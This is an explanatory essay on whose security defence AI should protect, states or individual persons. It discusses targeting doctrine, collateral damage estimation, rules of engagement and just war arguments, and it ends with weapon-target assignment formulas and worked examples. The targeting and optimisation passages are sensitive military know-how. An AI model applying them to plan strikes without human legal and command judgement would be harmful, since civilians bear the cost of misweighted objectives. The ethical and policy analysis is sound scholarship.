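# Whose security defence AI should be specified to protect: states or individual persons

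## What it means to specify a defence AI for someone's security

Defence AI is software that armed forces and security agencies use to find and track targets, recommend or carry out attacks, plan operations and watch people. Its builders have to specify what counts as a good result, which in war means deciding whose safety counts. Suppose a rocket crew on the ground floor of an apartment block is about to fire on nearby troops while families are still in the flats above. Software built to protect those troops and complete their mission recommends bombing the building at once. If the software is instead built to protect everyone within reach of the rockets or the bomb, it may recommend sending in infantry, which endangers soldiers to spare the families. Both programs use the same drone footage, but their recommendations differ because their builders gave them different instructions about whose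 lives to protect.

### The state, the person and the groups inside "persons"

The *referent of security* is the scholarly term for whatever a security policy aims to protect. Traditionally, the referent is the state. In Wavell Room's *The Logic of Human Security and Why it Matters*, an essay for a British military readership, Toby Fenton traces this view to realist theories of international politics, in which states are the things to secure and armed force is the means. The rival referent is the individual person. The view that policy should protect people rather than territory is called human security, and the UN Development Programme made it prominent in 1994. Fenton argues that it gained support because guarding a state against other states did little for people caught in civil wars or short of food, and even less for the many whose own state threatened them most.

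The two answers lead to two kinds of AI design. A *state-first specification* has the system pursue the state's military or political aims and treat harm to people outside the state either as a limit on its actions or as something to weigh against those aims. A *person-first specification* has the system protect individuals, whatever their nationality, and give weight to the state's aims only as far as they serve that goal.

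A state-first system under a strict limit may spare nearly everyone, and a person-first system may still recommend the bomb if the rockets threaten a crowded town, so neither label predicts how many people a system will kill. The two approaches differ when protecting people stops serving the state. Fenton, for instance, commends human security to the British military partly because people who feel insecure may act in ways that contribute to war, which makes easing the most dangerous insecurities a sensible use of military resources. A state-first army could accept all of this reasoning, but it would give the army a reason to protect villagers only while their fear made the war harder to win.

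"Persons" also covers at least four groups, and a designer who promises to put people first must still rank them or refuse to. State-first designers usually point to the state's own citizens, whom the state exists to protect and who may be far from the fighting. The state's soldiers are also persons, but they are its means of fighting too, and measures that reduce their risk (*force protection*) can increase the risk to someone else. In the apartment block, the bomb is the force-protection option. Foreign civilians have no vote in the attacking state and no place in its chain of command, so its software takes their safety into account only if law, policy or a designer requires it.

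Casualty estimates tend to leave out enemy soldiers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to US forces that a later version has replaced, defines collateral damage as accidental harm to people and objects that are not lawful targets. It puts accidental harm to enemy combatants under a separate heading, "additional damage", which the casualty estimate omits. But its glossary classes prisoners, the wounded, medics and chaplains as noncombatants, so the estimate does include enemy soldiers who are already wounded or captured. If nationality makes no difference, a person-first design has to give some weight to the life of the conscript loading the rockets, and state how much.

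### From finding a target to assessing the strike

Militaries divide the work of attacking into steps, and software can be used in nearly all of them. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several published doctrines into a cycle of four phases. Commanders set the goals. Staff then identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack. Forces carry out the mission, which involves finding the listed person or object again and striking. Afterwards, analysts assess how well the attack worked. In practice, the phases overlap and feed back into one another.

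"Worked" here refers to the effect on the target. Whether the attack also killed civilians is a matter for a civilian-harm assessment, and a military can assess the effect on the target without doing one. In podcast remarks that Defense Daily quoted, Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch raised the open question of whether the Pentagon's damage assessment after a strike includes civilians at all.

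A *decision-support system* is software that proposes targets or courses of action for a human to approve. Blanchard and Bruun divide the functions of these tools into describing (flagging a vehicle in an image), forecasting (where enemy troops will move) and recommending (which target to hit, and with what). One reported use is to generate target lists by correlation, so that a person whose daily movements resemble those of known suspects becomes a suspect too. Project Maven, the Pentagon program that *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) places at the centre of the US strikes on Iran, is one such system. Blanchard and Bruun found these tools in use, or about to be, in every phase except the setting of goals, where they judged meaningful use to be still largely aspirational.

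The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, defines an *autonomous weapon* as one that selects and engages targets by itself after someone activates it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what the term means. Such weapons need not involve AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons operate only in the mission phase, using target profiles that people fixed beforehand.

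The line between the two is less clear than the definitions suggest, because the same hardware can fall on either side depending on a setting. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system. The operator decides whether to engage the target in manual mode, while the system engages on its own in "auto-fire" mode.

The choice of whose security to protect takes effect differently in autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. In an autonomous weapon, a mistaken or callously drawn target profile leads directly to a death unless something stops the attack. In a decision-support system, a recommendation causes harm only if a person acts on it. That person can refuse but may not, because people tend to trust automated outputs over their own judgement (*automation bias*). Most of the present stakes are in decision support. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that, as of August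 2026, experts knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted humans, although an ICRC official told reporters that autonomous weapons were already in use on the battlefield. By contrast, according to the ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), decision-support tools are now fully part of armed conflict and are used mainly in planning, targeting and the evaluation of attacks.

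### The legal rules and the casualty estimate

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict and applies to AI as to any other means of fighting. Three of its rules matter most here. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) takes their wording from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions.

*Distinction* means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. The rocket crew qualify. An object is a military objective if its use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. An apartment block normally doesn't meet this test, but the crew may have turned it into a military objective by firing from it. The families upstairs remain civilians either way. Soldiers and scholars often call a building like this "dual-use", but Drinkall points out that the law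 has no such middle category, so the building either is a military objective or is not.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test concerns expectations, so a commander who reasonably expected little harm but caused a great deal has not necessarily broken the rule. It also requires weighing harm to persons against one side's military gain, and the treaty gives no common unit for measuring them.

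*Precautions* are the feasible steps that attackers must take to verify targets and to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, such as using a smaller bomb or attacking at a different hour. How much danger soldiers must accept to take a precaution depends on how one interprets "feasible".

All of these duties fall on people. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC stressed that the humans who use a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law. A specification can therefore make lawful conduct easier or harder, but nobody can meet a legal duty by citing the specification.

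Before a strike, staff try to predict the accidental harm, which is called *collateral damage estimation*. The Joint Chiefs' 2015 instruction reduced it to five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Could another weapon or method reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilian and noncombatant casualties will the strike cause? And would the harm be excessive relative to the advantage gained, and does the decision have to go to a higher command?

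To answer them, analysts draw a hazard zone around the target. If the zone contains nothing civilian, the estimate is "low" and they can stop. Otherwise, they add restrictions, such as a delayed fuse that buries the warhead before it explodes, and draw the zone again. They estimate the number of people hurt only at the last of five levels, using the affected floor area, the usual population density of that kind of building by day or night, and the share of occupants likely to become casualties.

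The estimate leaves out pedestrians and passing cars whose presence no one could predict, and it assumes that weapons work as designed. Its early levels model the victim as a standing person in a summer-weight uniform. The Joint Chiefs themselves report that most collateral damage incidents came from hitting a misidentified target, an error that hazard zones cannot detect.

This procedure puts the state first but includes serious attention to civilians. It calls for a less harmful weapon only if the mission can still succeed. The Joint Chiefs also described the method as a way to balance risk to the mission, risk to their own forces and risk of collateral damage, and warned that each added restriction could increase the danger to the mission and the troops.

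The *non-combatant casualty value* (NCV) is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval or does not go ahead. The Joint Chiefs used the broader word "casualties". Under the 2015 instruction, the Secretary of Defense or the President decided on any target whose estimate exceeded the NCV, unless they had delegated the decision. The NCV was never a legal standard. A strike below it could still be disproportionate, and a senior official could approve one above it.

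The NCV also varied with the value of the target. Peter Gersten, a retired air force officer who helped to run the campaign against the Islamic State, told Defense Daily that Osama bin Laden would have carried an NCV of 30 and a low-level commander typically zero. When Gersten asked for authority to exceed a limit, the head of US Central Command always left the decision to him. By his account, the NCV worked more as a prompt to consult a superior than as a ceiling, though Holewinski valued it for that because it forced a discussion of how much harm was acceptable. The Pentagon dropped NCVs in 2018 and told Defense Daily that it had found them neither effective nor useful.

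### Where the choice enters the system

A preference for protecting the state or the person can enter a defence AI through the objective its builders give it, the rules of engagement its users follow, or the tests it must pass.

A system's objective is whatever developers train it to achieve or prompt it to pursue. A tool that ranks targets by the threat they pose to friendly troops puts a rocket crew near the top. A tool that ranks them by the threat they pose to anyone may place a militia shelling a distant village higher. Blanchard and Bruun note that designers can end up making targeting decisions, such as which types of target a system should recognise, well before anyone deploys it. They also note that a tool for prioritising targets affects which ones its user sees. Even an officer who rejects half of the tool's suggestions is still choosing from a list that its designers shaped.

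*Rules of engagement* are a military's own orders on when, where and how its forces may use force. In the US system they also included the NCV and specified who could approve exceeding it. Changing these rules can change whose safety takes priority, even if the software stays the same. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports, citing more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, that the Trump administration lowered the level of authorisation required for lethal force and broadened the categories of target. The same software recommendation can now go ahead with a junior officer's approval where it would once have needed a senior officer's.

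Test criteria get less attention, perhaps because they sound technical. The main U.S. policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, covers only weapon systems, so it leaves out much decision-support software. The 2023 version calls for a weapon to show "appropriate performance, capability, reliability, effectiveness, and suitability under realistic conditions", and separately requires the people who use the weapon to follow the law of war. But either of the programs in the apartment-block case could pass as "effective", depending on who writes the test scenario and whether the test counts the family's deaths as a failure.

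Other evaluators explicitly consider harm to civilians. Drinkall scores language models in simulated wars by how often they choose civilian targets and by how many civilian deaths they accept, on average and at worst. A British discussion card, *What does it mean to assess and consider Human Centricity*, written in collaboration with the defence laboratory Dstl, is broader. It is meant to prompt developers to consider the effects on defence personnel, civilians, adversaries and society at large, under seven headings that range from physical safety to food and climate. It includes the possibility that operating a system could lead to domestic violence in the operator's home. The card is a prompt for discussion, not policy. It calls for developers to show that the benefits outweigh the harms, but does not explain how to weigh an adversary's safety against a soldier's.

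How much testing a system gets is part of the same choice. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense a week later, raising concerns that included compressed testing, and his office named US servicemembers, allied militaries and host-nation civilians as the people at risk. A shorter test programme might not endanger these groups equally, because trials that catch a weapon firing on its own side may miss one that fires on civilians.

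### Policing, borders and surveillance

Much security AI is used outside armed conflict. Police forces, border agencies and intelligence services use software to recognise faces, flag travellers and track phones. IHL applies only in armed conflict, so human rights law and domestic law govern this work instead. There are no enemy soldiers, and the person under observation may be a citizen whom the state exists to protect.

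NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's version of the 2026 defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals inside the United States. In its dispute with the Pentagon, the AI company Anthropic also refused to allow the tracking of citizens, among other uses. Such protections can still be limited. The British card includes a reminder to developers that freedom of expression or association may lawfully be narrowed in a public emergency.

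Protecting the state and protecting individual persons can conflict as sharply at a border as they do in the apartment block. Suppose a coastal camera detects an overloaded boat at night. Software built to secure the frontier alerts a patrol to turn the boat back, while software built to secure the people on board sends for a lifeboat.

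## Moral arguments for putting states or persons first

People who build software that turns back a boat, or bombs an apartment block to spare infantry, owe the people it endangers a justification for putting their safety second. Philosophers have discussed such justifications mainly in just war theory, the study of when and how it can be right to fight.

### Why a state might come first

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer made the best-known philosophical case for the state, deriving its right to territory and independence from the human rights of the people who live in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *War*, by the philosopher Seth Lazar, explains the derivation. Borders give people a space where they are safe from attack, and an invading army takes that safety away. Citizens have also made a common life over centuries, which is worth fighting for if they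 value it. And they have gradually given up some of their liberty to the community to secure greater freedom for everyone in it, which Walzer treated as an informal social contract.

Critics called Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* statist. In his 1980 essay *The Moral Standing of States*, he replied that his subject was the political community that underlies the state. He argued that foreign armies must stay out because a people governs itself through its state, so an invader can do a serious wrong without killing anyone.

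The next premise is that a state owes its own citizens more than it owes other people. *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror* (2005) builds a doctrine on this premise. It was written by Asa Kasher, a philosopher who advised the Israeli military's College of National Defense, and Amos Yadlin, a major general who had commanded the college. They hold that a democratic state's prime duty is to defend its citizens' lives. In their view, the state must respect everyone's human dignity, but the only non-citizens it is responsible for protecting are those under its "effective control", such as the inhabitants of territory it occupies.

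Kasher and Yadlin's last premise is that a soldier is a "citizen in uniform", in Israel often a conscript, whose life is as precious as anyone else's. The state therefore needs a compelling reason to endanger him. They argue that defending his fellow citizens is such a reason, but that sparing a foreign bystander in territory the state doesn't control is not.

From these premises they derive an order of priority for avoiding injury, with the strongest duty first:

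1. the state's own citizens who are not fighting
2. foreigners who have no part in terror and are under the state's effective control
3. the state's own soldiers in combat
4. foreigners who have no part in terror and are outside the state's effective control
5. foreigners indirectly involved in terror, such as a preacher who praises past suicide bombers
6. foreigners directly involved in terror, whom the state may injure "as required"

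The ranking applies only if the state did not itself cause the fighters and their neighbours to be mixed together. The disputed step places soldiers above the fourth group, civilians in territory the army does not control. The same families in an apartment block would rank above the soldiers if the army controlled the territory and below them if it did not.

People given a low rank still get some protection. Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, discuss a building that shelters a terrorist and several civilians. The army could bomb it, send in infantry, or use an armoured tractor to start collapsing the walls until the civilians leave and the terrorist surrenders. They choose the tractor because it spares the civilians without adding to the danger its crew already faces. They reject sending infantry because it would put soldiers at high risk and make success less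 likely, solely to reduce collateral damage. Without a tractor, the army could only bomb the building, if the expected harm were proportionate, or wait for a better chance.

### The hostages at Manara

Israel invaded Gaza in the winter of 2008–09. McMahan (2010) writes in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants* that Israeli forces killed more than a thousand Palestinians, most of them civilians in the view of most observers, and lost ten soldiers, four of them to friendly fire. Avishai Margalit and Walzer then argued against the ranking in *Israel: Civilians and Combatants* (2009), saying that soldiers must accept some risk to spare civilians on the enemy's side.

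Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, retells their main argument, in which Hezbollah fighters have captured an Israeli kibbutz, Manara, and the army has to retake it. If the hostages are Israelis, everyone expects the soldiers to accept some danger to avoid killing them. If the hostages are American Jews who came to support Israel, it would be strange for the soldiers to take less care because of a passport. If the Americans came to protest against Israel, their opinions can't matter to the army either. In the last case, the kibbutz members have escaped and Hezbollah has brought in Lebanese villagers as human shields. The villagers are foreigners too, perhaps with the same opinions as the protesters, so anyone who accepts each step has to conclude that the soldiers owe them the same care as the Israelis. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality*, a critique,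 calls this view the "as-if" thesis because it requires an army to fight as if the civilians on the other side were its own.

Margalit and Walzer want soldiers who come under fire from a roof to get close enough to see who is inside the building, or to aim directly at the fighters, before anyone calls in artillery. They don't ask soldiers to take suicidal risks or risks that would make the mission impossibly difficult. They argue that soldiers take on a risk when they put on a uniform and should not pass it to civilians. They add that a sharp line between soldiers and civilians is the only one that all sides can agree on, which makes it the best means of limiting a war's violence.

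Kasher and Yadlin answered in a June 2009 letter to The New York Review of Books. They wrote that Manara is in Israel, so every version of the story would be a police operation in which no collateral damage is legitimate. They agreed that an army should accept costs to reduce harm to civilians, but denied that "cost" has to mean danger. Israel had dropped leaflets and made more than 150,000 warning calls. They also argued that the rule would encourage terrorists to hide among their neighbours.

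Margalit and Walzer replied that an army with effective control of a place would not have to attack it. Kasher and Yadlin later defined effective control as established authority together with the ability to impose it, through battle if necessary. This definition separates Manara from Gaza, but only because Israel has legal authority over Manara and not over Gaza, a difference Margalit and Walzer had already dismissed as morally irrelevant. On warnings, Margalit and Walzer pointed to Vietnam, where American forces told civilians to leave "free fire zones" and some stayed because they were old or sick, feared looters or had nowhere to go. An army that wants to spare such people has to find out whether they have left, which is dangerous.

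Shlomo Avineri, a political scientist, objected that no elected leader would endanger soldiers for enemy civilians as readily as for the country's own. Margalit and Walzer largely agreed. They wrote that a state must protect its own civilians against every attack, but foreign civilians only from its own attacks. Israel could therefore send commandos to rescue its citizens at Entebbe without owing other countries' hostages the same. This concession makes their position much easier to accept, because they accept the state's special duties and deny only that those duties reduce the care it must take over whom it kills.

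The 2016 exchange was about how a state can justify to a soldier the danger it puts him in. Kasher and Yadlin think it can justify the danger of fighting terrorists, but not extra danger whose only purpose is to reduce collateral damage. They also complain that "some risk" is too vague to guide a large army, since each commander would set a different level. Walzer (2016), in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, answers that the need to avoid killing innocent people is one of the reasons a government can rightly give for putting soldiers at risk. He adds that his opponents already accept proportionality, which will sometimes rule out the attack that is safer for soldiers and leave only a more dangerous one. If they reject all such extra risk, they no longer treat proportionality as a real constraint.

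Walzer has the stronger argument in this exchange, but he shows only that some extra risk is obligatory. He gives no figure and thinks it would be presumptuous for a philosopher to try. An officer can apply a requirement that general, but a programmer who has to make software choose between two tactics needs a more definite one.

### Counting persons one at a time

Luban, Jeff McMahan, David Rodin and Cécile Fabre go further than Margalit and Walzer by questioning the standing of states as well as the conduct of armies. Much of this criticism rests on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls evaluative individualism, the view that a group matters morally only through what it contributes to its members' well-being. On this view, a state is a means of keeping its people safe, and its claims weaken when it fails to do so.

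Early critics, Luban among them, used this view against each of Walzer's foundations. They argued that in a divided country, freedom for the majority can mean oppression for a minority, so it is doubtful that there is a single common life to defend. They also argued that a metaphorical contract binds nobody, and that when other countries are considering a humanitarian intervention, the state is usually the greatest threat to the people it is supposed to keep safe. Fabre argues that individuals may defend their rights without acting through a state, so other groups can have the authority to wage war. She even allows that there could be a just cause for war against rich states whose policies violate the basic rights of the world's poor. Lazar replies that any such war would fail and leave the poor far worse off.

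The same attention to individuals changes who may be killed. Someone is *liable* to be killed if killing them would not wrong them. Walzer holds that all soldiers become liable by fighting, whatever their cause, and that civilians remain immune. McMahan holds that people become liable only if they are responsible for a wrongful threat. On his view, soldiers defending innocent people have done nothing to lose their rights, and a civilian who contributes significantly to an unjust war may be liable to some harms.

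McMahan's reply to Kasher and Yadlin begins with an analogy in which a mother sends her son on a dangerous errand and, because she has a duty to protect him, tells him to keep himself safe even if bystanders get hurt. Her duty gives him no more right to hurt them than an orphan would have. In the same way, a state's duty to its soldiers can't entitle them to do more harm to outsiders. If defending the country requires a greater sacrifice than the state may demand of its own citizens, the state certainly may not impose that sacrifice on foreigners. McMahan also notes that Kasher and Yadlin's argument could never favour Palestinian fighters, however just their cause, because they have no state with a duty to protect them.

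He gives two main reasons why soldiers should accept danger to avoid killing civilians. One is that it is their job, as it is for police officers and firefighters. The other is that killing is generally worse than letting someone die, even when the person a soldier lets die is himself. Abbate (2014) objects that a duty to take risks for all innocent civilians would make soldiers break their duties of obedience and loyalty and exceed what they owe to their comrades and their state. Another objection, made in a letter to The New York Review of Books, is that death is an occupational risk for professionals, whereas most Israeli soldiers are conscripts. McMahan replies that people can acquire a professional duty without choosing it, if their country needs an army and conscription is a fair way to raise one. He concedes that the job gives no such duty to someone unjustly forced to serve, but thinks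 such cases are rare in just wars.

McMahan argues that civilians who stand to benefit from a defence can fairly bear some of its risks. Suppose a government is about to kill fifty of its hundred prisoners, chosen at random, and a rescue would accidentally kill five of the hundred. The rescue would raise each prisoner's chance of survival from 50 to 95 percent, so all of them have reason to want it, including the five who will die. If the only other way to save the prisoners would kill five neutral bystanders, the rescuers should choose the option that kills five prisoners. McMahan also allows rescuers to shift a limited part of their own danger to the people they are rescuing, but he gives bystanders almost complete protection. Software built on this view would need information about what each civilian stood to gain from the attack.

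Luban's argument depends on fewer factual claims and rests on an ambiguity in the word "protect". An army exists to protect its own citizens from enemy violence, and it has no such general duty to foreigners. But the soldiers outside the apartment block are deciding whether to protect the families from the soldiers' own violence, and everyone has a duty not to inflict violence on the innocent. Luban compares taking less care to spare foreign civilians to driving less carefully abroad because the pedestrians are foreigners.

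He also offers a way to compare the dangers. An army can often engage at close range, which is riskier for soldiers, or from a distance, which is riskier for civilians. Luban's *risk transfer ratio* divides the risk that the distant attack adds for civilians by the risk that it removes for soldiers:

risk transfer ratio = (civilian risk at a distance − civilian risk at close range) ÷ (soldier risk at close range − soldier risk at a distance)

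A ratio of 20 means that soldiers avoid one unit of risk by placing 20 units on civilians. If all lives have equal worth, soldiers should not choose the distant attack when the ratio is above one. Luban thinks military honour requires more, and that soldiers should sometimes accept the greater share of the danger even when the ratio is well below one.

Luban illustrates this with Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who had to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out. In Luban's imaginary odds, if Germans are in the cellar, a warning gives Richards a 50 percent chance of injury or death, while throwing the grenade without one leaves him safe. If civilians are there, a warning saves them, and a grenade without one is certain to injure or kill them. The civilians' risk therefore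 seems to be twice Richards's. But if only one occupied cellar in ten contains Germans, the warning carries a risk of just 5 percent, and Luban puts the ratio at 20 to one. Strictly, it should be 18 to one, because he does not reduce the civilians' risk to account for the cellars without civilians. This does not affect his point that soldiers who think only about what happens if the enemy is inside will greatly overrate their own danger.

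Luban accepts that a 50 percent chance of injury or death may be too much to ask of anyone, even when the ratio favours the civilians, though a 5 percent chance may not be. Any rule based on his account therefore needs to cap the soldier's risk as well as limit the ratio.

### A bloodless invasion

Rodin's best-known argument is a problem for anyone who values states only for the safety they provide. Suppose an unjust invader would take over a country without killing anyone, provided nobody resists. Lazar suggests that the invasions of Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003 arguably fit this description. If the right of national defence comes from citizens' right to security, such a country has no right to fight, because its citizens' lives are in danger only if it resists. Yet most people believe a country may resist annexation.

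Rodin aimed this objection at Walzer's attempt to derive national defence from individual rights. It also applies to a person-first specification if "safety" means only survival. Software asked how to minimise deaths would then advise surrender to any invader who credibly promised not to kill people.

Fabre has answered that surrender would encourage other aggressors and that nobody can know in advance that an invasion will be bloodless. Those are good reasons to fight in most real cases, but they don't explain why resistance would be right if the promise were reliable. Other philosophers, including Thomas Hurka and Helen Frowe, appeal to people's interest in governing themselves. They argue that nobody may kill merely to protect their own vote, but that the combined political interests of millions of people can justify a war. Oddly, this would give larger countries a stronger right to defend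 themselves. Lazar suggests avoiding this result by setting a threshold, so that once enough people share the interest, additional numbers make no difference. Rodin himself has since argued for radically revising what counts as a just cause for war.

Counting political interests raises another problem. If people have a strong enough interest in good government, a foreign army might claim to serve that interest by overthrowing a bad government. Christopher Kutz warns that this reasoning could justify more interventions like the Iraq war. Lazar replies partly that interventions often fail. He also suggests that people want to be governed by their own nation, even imperfectly. This brings back much of what Walzer meant by a political community, but as something individuals care about. A person-first theory can therefore justify national defence, but only if it counts self-government among the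 things people need protected.

### Lazar on special duties and civilian immunity

Lazar accepts many of the criticisms of Walzer but rejects several of the critics' conclusions. On special duties, he notes that few people think a government should be wholly impartial. When it decides whether to fight, it may give its own citizens' political interests somewhat more weight than those of enemy citizens. Soldiers' duties to protect their comrades and compatriots can also count in favour of an attack.

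Civilian immunity is harder to defend if liability depends on responsibility. In modern industrial countries, as much as a quarter of the population works in war-related industries, and many more people pay taxes and vote. Many soldiers, on the other hand, contribute little. The historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed that only 15 to 25 percent of the Allied troops who had a chance to shoot during the Second World War did so. If a small degree of responsibility is enough to make someone liable, many civilians are legitimate targets, but if a high degree is required, many soldiers are not, and almost no war can be fought justly. Lazar calls this the *responsibility dilemma*. McMahan has tried to avoid it by arguing that civilians on the unjust side are almost always less responsible than its soldiers, but Lazar thinks this exaggerates the soldiers' responsibility and understates the civilians'.

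Lazar's own solution, developed in *Sparing Civilians* (2015), is that killing innocent civilians is worse than killing innocent soldiers. Attacks on civilians are often pointless, and those that work usually do so by using the victims' suffering to pressure others, whereas soldiers mostly kill other soldiers to remove a threat those soldiers pose. The attacker also has less reason to think that a civilian is a legitimate target, and civilians are more vulnerable and less able to defend themselves. Each of these reasons has exceptions, so Lazar relies on them together. He adds that soldiers implicitly tell the enemy that if it is going to fight, it should fight them.

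This account justifies killing some soldiers who have done nothing to deserve it, as the lesser evil, while keeping a strong presumption against killing civilians. It also limits special duties. Lazar defends loyalty to comrades but concludes that soldiers should give significant priority to civilians' lives over their own, which he describes as a stark contrast to existing practice. He therefore favours civilians on the question that divided Kasher and Yadlin from Margalit and Walzer.

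### Where protecting states and protecting persons part

The choice between protecting states and protecting persons may be a false one. Most people depend on a state for their safety, and those without a working one are often in great danger. Software that shoots down missiles heading for a city protects both the state and its people. The two aims also overlap within moral theories. Walzer grounds the state's rights in those of its citizens, and he defends national sovereignty while insisting that soldiers take risks for foreigners. A person can hold both views because the reasons for going to war differ from the reasons for fighting it in a particular way.

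The overlap is smallest in force protection. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO aircraft bombed from high altitude, beyond the range of Serbian anti-aircraft fire. NATO suffered no combat deaths but, as McMahan argues, killed more civilians than it would have by flying lower and sending ground troops. Some of the dead were ethnic Albanians, the people NATO had gone to war to protect. McMahan thinks NATO could fairly have asked them to share some of the risk, but not to bear nearly all of it.

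State-first planners also argue for sparing soldiers because an army that loses too many of them may lose the war. McMahan accepts that this can justify greater harm to civilians if the cause is just and the soldiers are needed. But he points out that it would equally justify letting civilians on the army's own side die, which defenders of force protection rarely propose. Luban objects that under this argument soldiers count twice, as human beings and as military assets, while everyone else counts once.

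The two aims diverge in wars of choice because the attacking state's citizens are in little danger. Kasher and Yadlin contrast Israel's fighting in Gaza, which they see as direct defence of Israelis, with the later American war in Afghanistan, where the troops were supposed to be protecting Afghans. They write that their doctrine did not fully apply in some periods of that war, so even on their account the soldier's priority depends on what the war is for. Blum and Luban (2015) argue in *Unsatisfying Wars* that states have to live with some bearable risk of attack and should generally not weigh it more heavily than risks from other sources. A planner who counted only citizens' safety might favour a war that removed a small danger to them but did terrible harm to foreigners.

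Protecting the state and protecting persons can directly conflict when a state endangers its own people, and this case helped win support for human security. Walzer allowed other countries to intervene only against crimes that "shock the moral conscience of mankind", because intervention damages a community's independence. Critics such as Simon Caney would permit it whenever it would serve individuals' rights better than staying out. Walzer's rule would leave many people whose governments abuse them without armed help, while Caney's would expose them to more wars fought in their name, which often make matters worse. Neither rule gives anyone a reason to build surveillance software that helps an abusive government hunt its critics. Only a view that valued the state's survival for its own sake could provide one, and none of these philosophers holds that view.

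### What each view would require of a designer

A designer who followed Kasher and Yadlin would need software that recorded each person's citizenship and involvement in terror, and whether the state controlled the place where they were. The software would first look for ways to reduce harm without endangering troops, such as warnings, delays and precise weapons. Under their principles, planners who can't estimate the probability of a threat should choose the course whose worst outcome is least bad, judged by the order of the state's duties. An unmeasured danger to citizens could then count for more than a well-understood danger to a foreign family. The ranking places a soldier above that family but doesn't settle how many families an army may endanger to save one soldier, so the designer would have to get that judgement from commanders or lawyers.

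Margalit and Walzer's view would require the software to ignore the civilians' nationality when recommending an attack, though not when deciding whom to rescue. Engineers could use the Manara story to test this by running the same scenario four times, changing only who the hostages were, and treating any change in the recommended method as a fault. Luban's version would also require estimates of the danger to soldiers and civilians under each tactic. He doubts that armies can usually calculate these, although an army that has searched hundreds of houses may know how often its troops were hurt. He also stresses that an army can withdraw, wait or go around a building. A designer whose software offers only bombing and storming has excluded these options, which might spare everyone.

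Luban would rather have whoever writes the rules of engagement set the level of risk than leave it to a soldier under fire, because the writer is calmer and isn't weighing his own life against a stranger's. The same is true of someone designing defence AI. But a designer who never faces the danger may find it too easy to demand courage from others, which is a reason to involve soldiers in setting that level.

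McMahan's theory would be the hardest to implement. The software would have to determine which side had the just cause and how responsible each person was for the threat, and no drone can observe either. McMahan himself doesn't want armies to act on such judgements. Almost everyone who fights an unjust war believes it is just, so he favours a law that forbids all intentional attacks on civilians and strictly limits accidental harm to them. A designer who agreed with him would treat civilians much as a designer who followed Luban would.

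The two views also differ on enemy soldiers, whose deaths the casualty estimate leaves out. If liability depends on what a person has done, wearing a uniform can't make that person's life worthless. On Lazar's account, killing the conscript who is loading the rockets is less bad than killing a child upstairs, but it still needs a justification. The software would have to check whether the army could stop the rockets without killing him.

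## How the choice enters an objective, a limit or a weight

A designer who has decided whose safety comes first still has to express that decision in a form that software can apply. Military analysts have worked on one such form, the *weapon-target assignment problem*, since the 1950s. The problem is to decide which weapons to fire at which targets.

### The standard formula

Planners give each target a value V, which represents how much they want to destroy it, and estimate the probability p that a given weapon will do so. They then look for the assignment that leaves the least target value standing, on average:

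minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here j indexes the targets and i the weapons, and x is 1 if weapon i goes to target j and 0 otherwise. The product after V is the chance that the target survives everything fired at it.

Suppose an army has three missiles, each with a 70 percent chance of destroying its target, and two targets worth 10 and 6. A target has a 30 percent chance of surviving one missile and a 9 percent chance of surviving two. Firing two missiles at the first target and one at the second leaves an expected surviving value of 10 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.7. The reverse leaves 3.54, and firing all three at the first target leaves 6.27, so the software recommends the first plan.

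This calculation does not depend on who lives next to either target. In *Distributed Marginal Return*, Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026) use a current version of it for drones or missile batteries that have to coordinate without a central command post, and add the cost of the weapons to the formula. They say in their introduction that advanced assignment algorithms minimise collateral damage, but neither part of their formula measures it. Better assignment might spare civilians by using fewer weapons, but only as a by-product.

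The formula can account for people through the values assigned to assets. Hosein and Athans (1990), in *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I*, study a defender who assigns values to its own assets and tries to save as much of that value as possible from incoming missiles. The assets include population centres, military installations, command posts and harbours. Somebody therefore has to choose the values that determine how much a town counts relative to a command post.

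In an example that Hosein and Athans plot, ten missiles are heading for one asset, each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping a missile, and any missile that gets through has a 90 percent chance of destroying the asset. One interceptor per missile saves the asset only about 14 percent of the time, while two per missile save it about 69 percent of the time. It can therefore be better to defend a few assets heavily and leave others with no protection. This can be harsh for a town, which may be left undefended because planners gave it a low value or because too many missiles are heading for it.

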